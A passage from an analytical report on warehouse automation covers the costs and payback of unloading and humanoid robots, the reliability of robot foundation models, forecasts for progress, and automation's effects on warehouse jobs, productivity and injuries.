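Hours of use matter most. A second shift cuts the robot's cost by 43 percent and makes it cheaper than a person in every row but the one with 5 percent exceptions. That row also understates the robot's cost, because it assumes exceptions don't slow the robot down. If it had to stop for two minutes at every exception, it would unload only about 270 boxes an hour, which is slower than a person.

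A faster robot saves money only if there are more boxes to unload. At a site with a million boxes a year, a robot that works twice as fast finishes earlier, but its fixed costs are still 9.6 cents a box. Annual volume is therefore the best test of whether a site should buy one. The robot in this example breaks even at about 1.1 million boxes a year, or four to five containers every working day. The average Stretch robot unloads no more than about a million a year, by the rough estimate in the previous section. Stretch's costs may differ, but this suggests that many sites are near the break-even point rather than far above it.

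### Does the robot pay for itself in 18 months?

Pickle says on its website that its robot typically pays for itself in about 18 months through labour savings, according to Transport Topics. The payback period is the purchase price divided by the net annual saving, so a $300,000 robot would have to save $200,000 a year to pay for itself in 18 months.

On two shifts, the robot in the example replaces about $203,000 of labour a year. After $66,500 for maintenance, software and human help, the saving is about $137,000, and the robot pays for itself in 26 months. On one shift it takes almost six years, longer than the robot's assumed life. Shortening the payback period to 18 months would require either about 105 hours of unloading a week or two shifts at a site where workers cost about $42 an hour.

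If the calculation leaves out maintenance, software and human help, the payback period on two shifts is just under 18 months. Pickle may have reached its figure differently, for example by assuming higher wages or a faster robot. Its claim is plausible for a busy site with expensive labour, but a poor guide to what a typical warehouse would save.

UPS's plans suggest a slower return on automation as a whole. The company is investing $9 billion over four years and aims to save $3 billion by 2028. Even if it saves that much every year, recovering the investment would take three years. However, the programme covers much more than unloading robots.

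### Does a humanoid cost $2 an hour or $51?

Estimates for humanoid robots differ even more. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, November 2026) contrasts a projected cost of $2 an hour with about $51 for Digit. The two figures are for different robots at different times and measure different things.

The figure of $2 an hour comes from *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger. It is the projected operating cost of an advanced humanoid that sells for $20,000 to $30,000, a price range Roland Berger expects by 2035. The consultancy's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), also describes the $2 as a future running cost.

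Commentators disagree about what the $2 an hour includes. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, lists energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, and excludes buying or leasing the robot. Rojas also excludes the purchase but includes depreciation, which is normally the purchase price spread over the robot's life. A $20,000 to $30,000 robot working single shifts for five years would cost $2 to $3 an hour before electricity, so the $2 could cover the purchase only if the robot worked far more hours.

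The $51 is based on prices in a Form S-4, a US securities filing, dated September 4, 2026. Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that plans to merge with Agility, submitted it. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a customer can lease a Digit for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. The customer can also buy one for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

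A year's lease costs $102,000. Spreading the deployment fee over five years adds $5,000, and dividing the total by 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours) gives $51. The same filing supports several other hourly costs:

| Arrangement | Hours of use | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, with deployment fee | 40 a week | $51 |
| Lease, without deployment fee | 40 a week | $49 |
| Purchase, with all fees | 2,000 a year | $40 |
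| Purchase, with all fees | 4,000 a year | $20 |
| Lease, with deployment fee | 120 a week | $17 |

At the $30.50 hourly wage Agility uses, a leased Digit has to work about 68 hours a week to break even. Agility claims that a customer who buys the robot recovers its price in about 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this figure assumes 120 hours of work a week and leaves out the deployment fee and the annual charge. With both included, payback takes about 1.4 years at 120 hours a week and eight years at 40 hours, which is longer than the five years Agility assumes the robot will last.

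All these figures treat an hour of Digit's work as equal to an hour of a person's. Rojas notes that Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, and Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that applies to Digit, a leased pair would cost $34 per worker-hour even at 120 hours a week, which is more than the worker costs. A purchased pair would cost about $26. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who supervise the robots.

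The task is also relatively easy. The Robot Report describes one early site where Digit takes totes from mobile robots and places them on a conveyor, so it never has to grasp loose items.

The five-year life is uncertain too. Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the filing. Most of that equipment was robots already at work, so Sankar suspects that older models are going out of service early. Digit has fairly simple grippers, and more dexterous hands could shorten the life further. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

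The $51 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a single-shift warehouse would pay to lease a Digit at the prices in the filing, while the $2 figure is a projection for a much cheaper robot that nobody sells yet.

### Why might companies wait even if the robot is cheaper?

Demand in many warehouses rises sharply before Christmas. An employer can hire temporary workers for a few weeks, but a robot costs money all year. If a site bought the robot from the worked example for extra unloading and needed it for only two months, with two shifts a day, each box would cost about 30 cents. Temporary workers would be cheaper even if they cost twice as much as regular staff. A site could buy robots for its normal volume and use people for the peak, but it would need workstations, managers and training for both.

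A long lease doesn't remove this problem. Agility's main order is for three years at a fixed monthly fee. Sankar warns that a robot able to work 20 hours a day could end up at a site that runs only one shift a day in February.

Low wages also delay automation. Sankar cites official US figures showing a median wage of $18.38 an hour for hand labourers and material movers in May 2025, and estimates a full cost of $24 to $28 with taxes and benefits or agency fees. At that cost, a leased Digit would need to work 73 to 86 hours a week to break even, instead of 68. A robot that saves money in the US may not do so in a country where wages are far lower.

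Companies that run warehouses for other businesses have another reason to be careful about automating, because their clients and goods can change. Eric Ritchey, a vice president at one such company, Komar Distribution Services, told Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, that his firm has no interest in full automation. Robots can handle only certain sizes and shapes, so a warehouse built around them might have to turn away future customers.

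A short contract matters most when the company can't move the equipment. A robot on wheels can go to another site when the contract ends, but storage machinery bolted to the floor usually can't. If an unloading robot had to pay for itself over a three-year contract instead of five years, its cost on two shifts would rise from 6.3 to 8.3 cents a box, still less than a person's. On one shift, it would cost 15.1 cents a box.

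Installation costs vary in the same way. Pickle's robot works in existing warehouses without extensive upgrades, which is one of its main selling points. The cost of large storage systems is much harder to justify. René de Koster, a co-author of the 2007 review of order picking, told Issue Number One that some forms of automation cost so much that companies can hardly earn the money back, and that they need "a very long horizon".

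Many humanoid robots still work behind barriers, although they are meant to fit into buildings designed for people. *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the difficulty of fitting 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own enclosure. Agility designed the next version of Digit to work without barriers and plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. Safety standards for such robots are still being developed.

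A new picking robot also needs engineers to connect it to the software that tracks orders and stock, so that it can receive instructions and report every item it moves or fails to move. Engineers have to adjust the robot to local goods too. Huxiu reports that robots from the Chinese company Robotera handled only about 100 items an hour when they started at a real logistics centre. After half a year of adjustments they reached 1,200, roughly the speed of a skilled worker. The published results don't include the cost of the engineers' time.

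Surveys also point to money as an obstacle. In a 2025 report by MHI, a trade association for the logistics industry, the main barriers to automation were lack of budget, lack of a clear business case and poor understanding of the technology. FreightWaves' *Warehouse automation surging ahead despite projected slowdown* reports that 41 percent of supply chain leaders used robotics and automation, and that MHI expected 83 percent to do so within five years. MHI's members include equipment suppliers, so it has some incentive to be optimistic.

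As in the trade magazine's survey, some of these users probably still pick everything by hand. A weak business case can also result from limited capability, since a robot that often needs help costs more per item.

### What if prices keep falling?

Robots should become cheaper as manufacturers build more of them. Sankar reports that Agility spends about $150,000 to build each Digit robot, and aims to cut that to $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two targets, the cost would fall by about 24 percent each time annual production doubled.

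IDTechEx also predicts that the average price of a humanoid will drop from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030. According to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*, heavily used industrial robots could cost less than $5 an hour to operate by around 2030.

Actual sales provide much less evidence. Sankar found one completed order in Agility's filing, for five robots at $210,000 each, with a deposit in 2024. The buyer was an investor in Agility, so that price may not be typical. The $200,000 price for the next version is only 5 percent lower, though the new robot should also be more capable.

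Agility also needs large orders to reach the lower costs. Its order book of more than $300 million is a single contract for 1,000 leased robots, and the contract depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the deal is weaker evidence that the robots are worth their price.

Some specialised robots are already much cheaper. In 2025 the automation company Brightpick advertised a mobile picking robot from $1,900 a month, with an average speed of 70 to 80 picks an hour. If it works one shift a day, each pick costs about 15 cents, before the cost of exceptions. A person who walked between shelves and picked at the same speed would cost about 41 cents a pick. But a person at a goods-to-person station who picked 400 items an hour would cost less than 8 cents a pick, not counting the machines that bring the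 goods. The robot is therefore most competitive in warehouses where workers still walk between shelves.

A lower purchase price also leaves the other costs in place. If a Digit cost $30,000 instead of $200,000 and Agility's fees stayed the same, the cost on one shift would fall from $40 to $23 an hour. It would fall to $12.50 if Agility also cut its fees to the $15,000 a year it expects to spend on software and maintenance. Even then, if it took two robots to match one worker's output, they would together cost $25 an hour.

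The truck-unloading example has a similar limit. With exceptions at 1 percent, halving the robot's price would make it cheaper than a person even on one shift, so many smaller warehouses could save money by using it. With exceptions at 5 percent, a robot that cost nothing to buy would still cost 9.2 cents a box, only a cent less than a person.

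## Can general-purpose robots and learned control close the gap soon?

A cheaper robot is still expensive to run if people often have to help it. Better AI could reduce how often it needs that help and let one machine learn many jobs. Much of the industry's hope now rests on robot foundation models, large neural networks trained on varied robot, video or simulation data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. These models improved rapidly in 2026, but with unfamiliar objects and places they are still far less reliable than a warehouse needs.

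### From a camera image to a motor command

The specialised robots in Amazon's warehouses already use machine learning. But engineers decided how to divide up the work, so Vulcan Stow has one program that estimates the free space in a bin, another that matches items to bins, and others that control the movement. A foundation model learns most of the path from image to movement as a single problem. A typical model repeats four steps many times during a task:

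1. Cameras photograph the scene, and software turns the images and a written instruction, such as "put the toothpaste in the tote", into numbers the network can process.
2. The network combines these with the current position of the robot's joints and any readings from touch sensors.
3. It produces a short series of movements for the arm and gripper.
4. Motor controllers carry out the movements while the cameras take new pictures, so the robot can correct itself if an object slips.

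Large networks react too slowly to control contact directly, so some companies split the work between a slow part and a fast part. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* describes an early example from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. The slow part of its Helix model interprets the scene and the instruction. The fast part sends 200 commands a second to the upper body, which can move in 35 independent ways. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version in which the fast part also controls the legs and receives data from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors.

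Developers disagree about what a model should learn from first. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, describes several approaches. Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence build vision-language-action models, which start from models that have already learned from images and text. The humanoid maker 1X starts with a model that generates video, Skild AI relies on huge numbers of simulated robots, and Generalist uses recordings of real physical work.

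The argument for video is that a model that can predict what a scene will look like next has already learned something about how objects move. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a fairly small model of this kind, which predicts both the robot's next action and that action's effect on the scene. The model set a record on a robot-control benchmark with less than half the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) of the previous best open model, and ran up to four times as fast.

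General-purpose AI models can also control robots, but they are better at deciding where a hand should go than at moving it there. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models with direct control of a robot's joints succeeded in 20 percent of trials without training on the task. They did much better when they only chose target positions and conventional software worked out the joint movements. Progress in chatbots will therefore help robots plan, but it may help them less at the moment of contact, when many grasps fail.

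There is good evidence that broad training helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. But it had also been trained further on those tasks, so the comparison does not show that a robot can do a new job without training for it.

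### How reliable are robots with unfamiliar things?

For the largest public test of 2026, Figure rented 30 houses and flats in the San Francisco Bay Area in September and had robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. In a blind evaluation, the robots' new model, Helix 2.5, completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. With 420 trials, chance alone could shift the result by about five percentage points in either direction.

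The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the model on all three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and it failed if a person stepped in even once for safety.

A 56 percent success rate on a long chore can reflect much higher reliability on each item. If the robot passed the tidying test at the average rate and every failure came from mishandling a single toy, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time, including any second attempts. But a warehouse robot that handled 400 items an hour with the same reliability would still need help about every four minutes.

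The next table compares this result with others. All rows except the first come from Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, so some of these systems have probably improved since.

| System and task | Conditions | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, three household chores | 30 new homes, new objects | 56% | Over five minutes for four towels |
| Physical Intelligence, fiddly tasks such as using a key | Usually under nine hours of training data per task | About 52% | About a fifth of human speed with the key |
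| Physical Intelligence, folding laundry | T-shirts and shorts; harder items such as jeans | 95%; 75% | A tenth of human speed or less for jeans |
| Figure, turning and moving parcels | One-hour demonstration, fixed station | Over 95% | About a quarter of human speed |
| Dyna Robotics, folding napkins | The same kind of item for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |

Robots did best when they repeated one simple job. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins without help, and the company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers, with 99 percent passing quality checks. This is an achievement in handling because towels are soft and hard to model, but the robots never had to find one towel among 30 different products.

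Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new objects, places and tasks is the main obstacle, and that speed matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is true for laundry, which can wait, but less so for a picking station, where a slow robot delays orders and takes up space that a faster worker could use. Helix 2.5 took more than 75 seconds per towel, calculated from the time reported in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

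A robot controlled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 model plugged and unplugged power, USB and network cables on the front of a computer, and one of the company's robots laced a shoe, taking about four times as long as a person. A robot that can do such work probably has enough precision for most warehouse items, but it may not be able to find and remove an item wedged into a crowded bin.

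Rivière and Denain put reliability much higher for warehouse picking itself, at over 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent, based on interviews with roboticists. They cite Amazon's Vulcan as an example, but Amazon's engineers found that Vulcan stowed items successfully in only about 86 percent of attempts, though just 0.24 percent of attempts damaged anything. The interviewees may have been thinking of easier systems, or they may have counted a harmless failed attempt as reliable behaviour. Either way, Amazon's count is better evidence of how much human help the robot needs.

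### Does more data bring predictable progress?

In a controlled comparison, Figure also trained two models with the same design, robots and recordings of the three chores. Only one had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour. The success rate was 56 percent with Index and 9 percent without it. This is strong evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot something useful. Goldberg and Brooks both doubted that ordinary video could do this.

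爱范儿 reports that performance rose predictably as Figure added more of this data, in a pattern like the "scaling laws" of language models. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's rivals say the model does not generalise at all. Their claim seems too strong given the 30 unfamiliar homes, but three chores are a narrow basis for a general law.

A predictable improvement can also be too slow to matter. If ten times as much data halves the failure rate, reducing failures from 44 percent to 1 percent would take almost 300,000 times as much data. If ten times as much data instead cuts failures by a factor of ten, the same reduction would take only 44 times as much. A forecast therefore depends on how quickly failures decline as data increases, and on whether that rate holds when only rare failures are left.

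Generalist has reported the largest jump in reliability. Its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, raised the average success rate on several simple tasks from 64 to 99 percent, according to the journalist Li (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*. Failures fell by a factor of 36, while the training data less than doubled, from 270,000 hours to about half a million, so better training methods or a better model must explain much of the gain. This is encouraging for anyone who expects AI research to speed up robotics, because methods can improve faster than people can record data.

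GEN-1.5 followed in August. A researcher performs a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of simple hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. In another demonstration, the researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

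This flexibility could be valuable to a warehouse that keeps adding products, because an engineer might show the robot how to handle a new type of packaging instead of collecting hundreds of examples. But the demonstrations show what the model can do without showing how often it fails, which a warehouse also needs to know.

Skills can also transfer between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes how the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks, but its training included no demonstrations of folding on them. If this works widely, a company could replace its robots without starting its data collection again.

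Most users still have to do some training of their own. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt its models. A company records demonstrations of its task, trains the model on them and tests it on its own robot. It then uses any failures to decide which demonstrations to record next. One customer, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of this. The models mostly run on remote computers, and some early users had trouble with their network connections.

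### Amazon's FAR-1

In December 2026 Amazon presented FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model for robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes it as a common base for navigation and handling systems. The model processes text, images and depth maps, marks the outline of each object, and can predict how a scene will change. Robots have often used a separate program for each of these functions.

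About 60 billion of FAR-1's parameters belong to a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each calculation. This saves enough computation for FAR-1 to turn a new camera image into a short response in under 200 milliseconds. That is fast for its size, but Figure's Helix sends about 40 motor commands in that time, so a robot built on FAR-1 would probably still need a faster low-level controller.

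FAR-1's published results are mostly about vision. On a test of finding and outlining objects from a description, it scored 58.1, against 54.1 for Meta's specialised SAM 3 model. It was also good at judging distance, especially with several views or moving scenes. Better depth estimates should help with clear plastic and shiny packets, where ordinary depth cameras work poorly. But faulty vision caused only 28 percent of the failed grasps in the all-day test of Cartman, the 2017 competition winner. If that share still held, perfect vision would leave almost three-quarters of the failed grasps.

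Amazon has about 500 production robots in the programme and plans a tenfold expansion in 2027. Five thousand robots would be about half a percent of its fleet, but more than the few thousand handling arms Huxiu counted. Closed parcels already suit robots, so 5,000 more parcel-sorting arms would affect jobs much less than 5,000 arms that could pick loose items from a pod.

### What humanoid robots do at work

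Humanoid robots get more attention than robot arms, but most of their paid work so far has been simpler. By November 2025, Agility's Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. A person moving one tote every ten seconds would do that in about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. The totes are a standard size and the route is known, so Digit's work there is more like conveying than picking.

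GXO also plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids from another American company, Apptronik, over four years. The plan depends on trials and is not a firm order. Even if the trials succeed, GXO would add at most 250 of them a year on average across all its warehouses.

Figure has the best-documented factory pilot. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company's previous robot, Figure 02, spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW put up extra barriers and improved the plant's wireless network. The robot had to place the parts precisely, which is difficult, but the parts were familiar and rigid.

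The pilot also exposed weaknesses in the robot's forearm and wrist electronics, and Figure redesigned those parts for its next model. According to Sacra's *figure ai*, the company has since placed 40 of the new robots at the same plant. That is enough to reveal new faults, but tiny compared with the 600,000 or more industrial robots that factories install each year.

Companies that sell humanoids for the home do not promise full autonomy either. 1X's $20,000 NEO comes with basic skills, and owners can book a remote human expert for harder tasks. Warehouses could use remote operators in the same way. An operator could resolve a robot's error from a desk instead of walking to the machine, but could pick a burst bag of rice off the floor only if the robot's hands were good enough.

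### Would AI research speed up robotics?

Forecasters disagree about how much we can infer from these results about the next few years. Those who expect rapid progress argue that AI systems will soon do much of the research. These systems could write training software, design grippers, build simulations and search millions of recorded failures for patterns. If software is the bottleneck, a large increase in research effort could close the gap quickly.

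Figure's comparison supports this view, since changing only the training raised success from 9 to 56 percent on the same hardware. Simulation can help too. Figure trained one of Helix 02's lower-level controllers in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, then used it on real robots. Data collection is also growing fast. 腾讯科技 reports that Index gains about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, it would match the amount of data used to train Generalist's GEN-1 in ten days. Unless Figure's recordings include more than cameras can capture, most of this data lacks the contact forces that Brooks considers essential.

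Sceptics reply that physical work takes time however clever the researchers are. A simple formula shows why this matters. If software accounts for a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the whole project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

FedEx and Dexterity spent almost three years on development and testing before they expanded their truck-loading robot. If half of that was software work and AI had made that half ten times faster, the project would have taken about 20 months. If software was 80 percent of the work, it would have taken about ten months. The two sides disagree partly about the software share, *s*, which nobody has measured well.

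Physical trials may be less of an obstacle than they seem, at least for quick tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 successes in a row. A robot that stows 224 items an hour could make that many attempts within 14 hours, and ten robots could make them in under an hour and a half. Every major software update needs a new test, but engineers could still test many updates a year. Trials of trailer loading would take much longer. At two hours per trailer, 3,000 trials would take one robot 250 days of nonstop work, and some bad loads collapse only once the trailer is on the road.

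Improvements in durability are harder to speed up, and advanced robotic hands still last less than a year in heavy use. Testing a hundred hands for a month can reveal early faults, but not how a hand performs after a year of dust, impacts and cable wear. Engineers can run a hand harder than normal to age it faster, though this may cause different faults from ordinary use. Better AI could help design a stronger hand, but engineers would still have to test how long it lasts.

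Setting up each site also takes time. Robotera's machines needed half a year of adjustments to reach a skilled worker's speed. Foundation models should shorten this, as Almond's four days suggest, but they can't shorten the wait for safety approval or for a quiet season to rebuild a workstation. Faster development also doesn't guarantee a useful product. Amazon built Blue Jay unusually quickly and dropped it within months.

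Manufacturing capacity is a much bigger constraint for humanoids than for robot arms. About 6,850 stowing cells could do 80 percent of Amazon's manual stowing, by the earlier estimate. Each cell needs several moving arms, but the total is only a few percent of the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in a year. Agility, by comparison, is still working towards building 1,000 humanoids a year.

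If the optimists are right, robots in 2028 should be picking products they have never seen from crowded bins, at close to human speed, and needing help with fewer than one item in 1,000. Setting up a new site should take weeks. Amazon's FAR-1 programme should have grown well past 5,000 robots, many of them handling loose goods, and humanoids should have moved from handling totes to handling mixed items without long training for each job.

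If physical limits matter more, laboratory robots in 2028 will handle unfamiliar objects remarkably well, but most humanoids at work will still be carrying totes or placing known parts, and companies will often replace their hands. Picking robots will handle the easier products, and people will handle the rest. Large orders such as GXO's will be running late or waiting on trials.

The optimistic case is more plausible for fixed arms than for humanoids. Fixed arms can use suction cups and paddles that already survive warehouse work, manufacturers can build the arms in large numbers, and each arm can test thousands of grasps a day. Vulcan's arm is already almost fast enough, so it would gain most from better decisions about which items to attempt and how to move them. Learned models have been improving quickly at this kind of problem. A humanoid needs the same improvements and also a durable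 hand.

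## What has automation done to warehouse jobs and productivity?

Mobile robots have let workers pick two to three times as many items an hour at some sites. But US warehouses employ far more people than they did before the robots arrived, and in official statistics their output per hour has fallen sharply. The main reason is probably online shopping, which needs much more handling per item than supplying shops does.

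The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* page lists industry employment of 1,836,400 in November 2026. Hours worked in 2025 were about 3.4 times their level in 2000. If average hours per worker haven't changed, the industry had about 540,000 jobs in 2000.

The next table combines *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing* and *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing*, two series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Output is hours multiplied by output per hour. The 2025 column also uses the bureau's latest growth rates, which include revisions for recent years.

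| Index, 2017 = 100 | 2000 | 2014 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 51 | 71 | 175 | 172 |
| Output per hour | 85 | 123 | 66 | about 65 |
| Output | 43 | 87 | 115 | about 112 |

From 2000 to 2014, output doubled while hours rose by only 39 percent. After that, output grew by about another 29 percent, but hours rose by 143 percent. Output per hour fell every year from 2015 to 2024. It rose by 1.3 percent in 2025 but was still 47 percent below its peak.

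The work itself changed, and robots probably did not make workers less productive. Suppose a forklift driver takes five minutes to load a pallet of 500 identical items for a shop. If 500 households order those items separately, someone has to pick each one. Even at 400 picks an hour, a fast rate for a goods-to-person station, that takes 75 minutes, or 15 times as long, not counting packing.

The output index should count this as extra output, since customers pay for it. But statisticians usually estimate a service industry's output from its revenue, adjusted for price changes, and a retailer that runs its own warehouse doesn't bill itself for each pick. The index probably misses much of the additional handling, so productivity has likely fallen less than measured.

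Online shopping adds hours of warehouse work while automation removes them, so their effects are hard to separate. Hours rose about 2.4-fold between 2014 and 2025. If warehouses picked five times as many items and robots doubled the number each worker could pick in an hour, hours would rise 2.5-fold. But they would rise almost as much if warehouses picked 2.4 times as many items without any automation. The national figures don't include the number of items picked, so we can't use them to determine which is closer to the truth.

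The evidence from the years since the pandemic boom is no clearer. Between 2022 and 2025, the industry's capital input, which includes buildings as well as machines, grew by about 13 percent. Hours worked fell by 1.5 percent, but output fell by about 3 percent, so weaker demand could explain the fall in hours. If automation were the main cause, output per hour should have risen, but it fell.

### How many people handle goods for a living?

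Most people who move goods by hand work outside the warehousing industry, in settings such as shops, factories and parcel depots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts them by occupation. Multiplying their number by their average pay gives an estimate of their total wages.

| Occupation, May 2025 | People | Mean annual pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
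| Hand labourers and material movers | 2,950,280 | $42,260 | $124.7 billion |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2,833,810 | $39,540 | $112.0 billion |
| Hand packers | 559,820 | $37,540 | $21.0 billion |
| All three | 6,343,910 | $40,630 | $257.7 billion |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10,849 billion |

These three occupations make up 4.1 percent of employees and receive 2.4 percent of wages ($257.7 billion ÷ $10,849 billion). The true wage share is probably a little lower, because the annual figures are based on a 2,080-hour work year and many shop stockers work part time.

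The share also depends on which jobs count as handling. Hand labourers and order fillers in the warehousing industry number about 891,000 and together earn about $41 billion, or 0.4 percent of all US wages. Adding the 983,300 light truck drivers, many of whom carry parcels to the door, would raise the 2.4 percent share to 2.8 percent. Cooks, nurses and mechanics also work with their hands, so none of these figures measures the total cost of physical work.

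### Amazon's robots and employees

Amazon had more than one million robots by mid-2025, according to Axios (2025). It still employed more than 1.5 million people full-time and part-time, according to its 2025 annual report, as cited in 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

Amazon shipped about 175 packages per employee in 2016 and about 3,870 in 2025, a 22-fold increase, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Futurism. This probably overstates the gain in productivity, because the analysis counted only packages that Amazon shipped itself, and Amazon used to leave much more of its delivery to other companies. *Amazon projects reduced reliance on USPS, UPS for delivery* (Garland, 2026) reports that Amazon now expects to deliver over 86 percent of its packages itself in 2027.

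This change could account for most of the increase. As an invented example, if Amazon had shipped 5 percent of its packages itself at the start and 80 percent at the end, the ratio would have risen 16-fold with no improvement in its warehouses, leaving a gain of about 38 percent. The ratio is also flawed because it includes packages delivered by contract drivers but doesn't count those drivers as Amazon employees. A New York Times article, which apicciano excerpts in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, describes an "army of contract drivers" working for Amazon.

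The Journal also found that Amazon averaged about 670 employees per facility, the lowest in 16 years. Robots may have contributed, but so did the many small delivery stations Amazon has opened. If a company with one warehouse of 2,500 people adds three delivery stations of 150 people each, its average falls to about 740 without anyone losing a job.

#### The plan to avoid 600,000 hires

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about automation. According to GeekWire, Amazon's robotics team wanted to automate up to 75 percent of operations by 2033 and expected to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people while sales kept growing. Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon robots may replace 500K-plus jobs in years ahead* (2025) reports that Amazon expected to avoid more than 160,000 US hires within two years.

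The documents mostly concern people Amazon would otherwise have hired, although headlines about replacing more than half a million jobs suggested mass layoffs. Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, puts Amazon's US workforce at almost 1.2 million. If that number stayed flat until 2033 and automation replaced 600,000 extra hires, 1.2 million people would be doing work that would otherwise need 1.8 million. Automation would have to raise output per employee by 50 percent in eight years, or about 5 percent a year. That would be rapid, but it wouldn't require warehouses without people.

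In reply, Amazon pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season, but it didn't say how many of those jobs were full-time. A representative of its robotics business also told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with many more robots could still have a thousand employees or more, because it would process more orders and run into more problems that need a person. This is compatible with the leaked plan, since each warehouse could keep its staff while Amazon opened fewer warehouses than it would have needed without robots.

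Amazon has since announced more than 300,000 holiday jobs for 2026, 20 percent more than a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). These jobs are weak evidence against the plan, because temporary workers are usually cheaper than robots for a short peak.

Employment at Amazon's Tracy warehouse has also grown, from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000 now, Stenlund reports. Amazon attributes the growth to higher demand. It says its newer, more automated sites are about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, 3,000 people at Tracy do work that would need 3,750 at an older site, so automation would have saved the labour of 750 people even though employment tripled.

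Amazon dropped Blue Jay but is still planning more automation. In August 2026 another leaked document described Project Tetromino, an effort to build "fully automated" delivery stations. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the project could use storage trays from the start-up Boxbot to put parcels in the right order for loading vehicles. Putting the parcels in standard containers would again reduce the need for dexterity.

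Outsiders can't easily check whether Amazon is avoiding 160,000 hires, because that depends on how many people it would have hired without the robots. A flat workforce could result from automation, slower growth or more use of contractors. Items handled per hour of labour at each warehouse would be a better guide than headcount.

### How robots change the pace of work and injuries

The most detailed comparison of robotic and conventional warehouses is about safety. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found that robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries include strains and repetitive-motion problems that may lead to lighter duties.

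The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. It used difference-in-differences-in-differences, which compares changes in injury rates across several groupings of sites and periods. This removes the effects of lasting differences between warehouses and of events that affect all of them equally, but it can't rule out the effects of every other change at the robotic sites.

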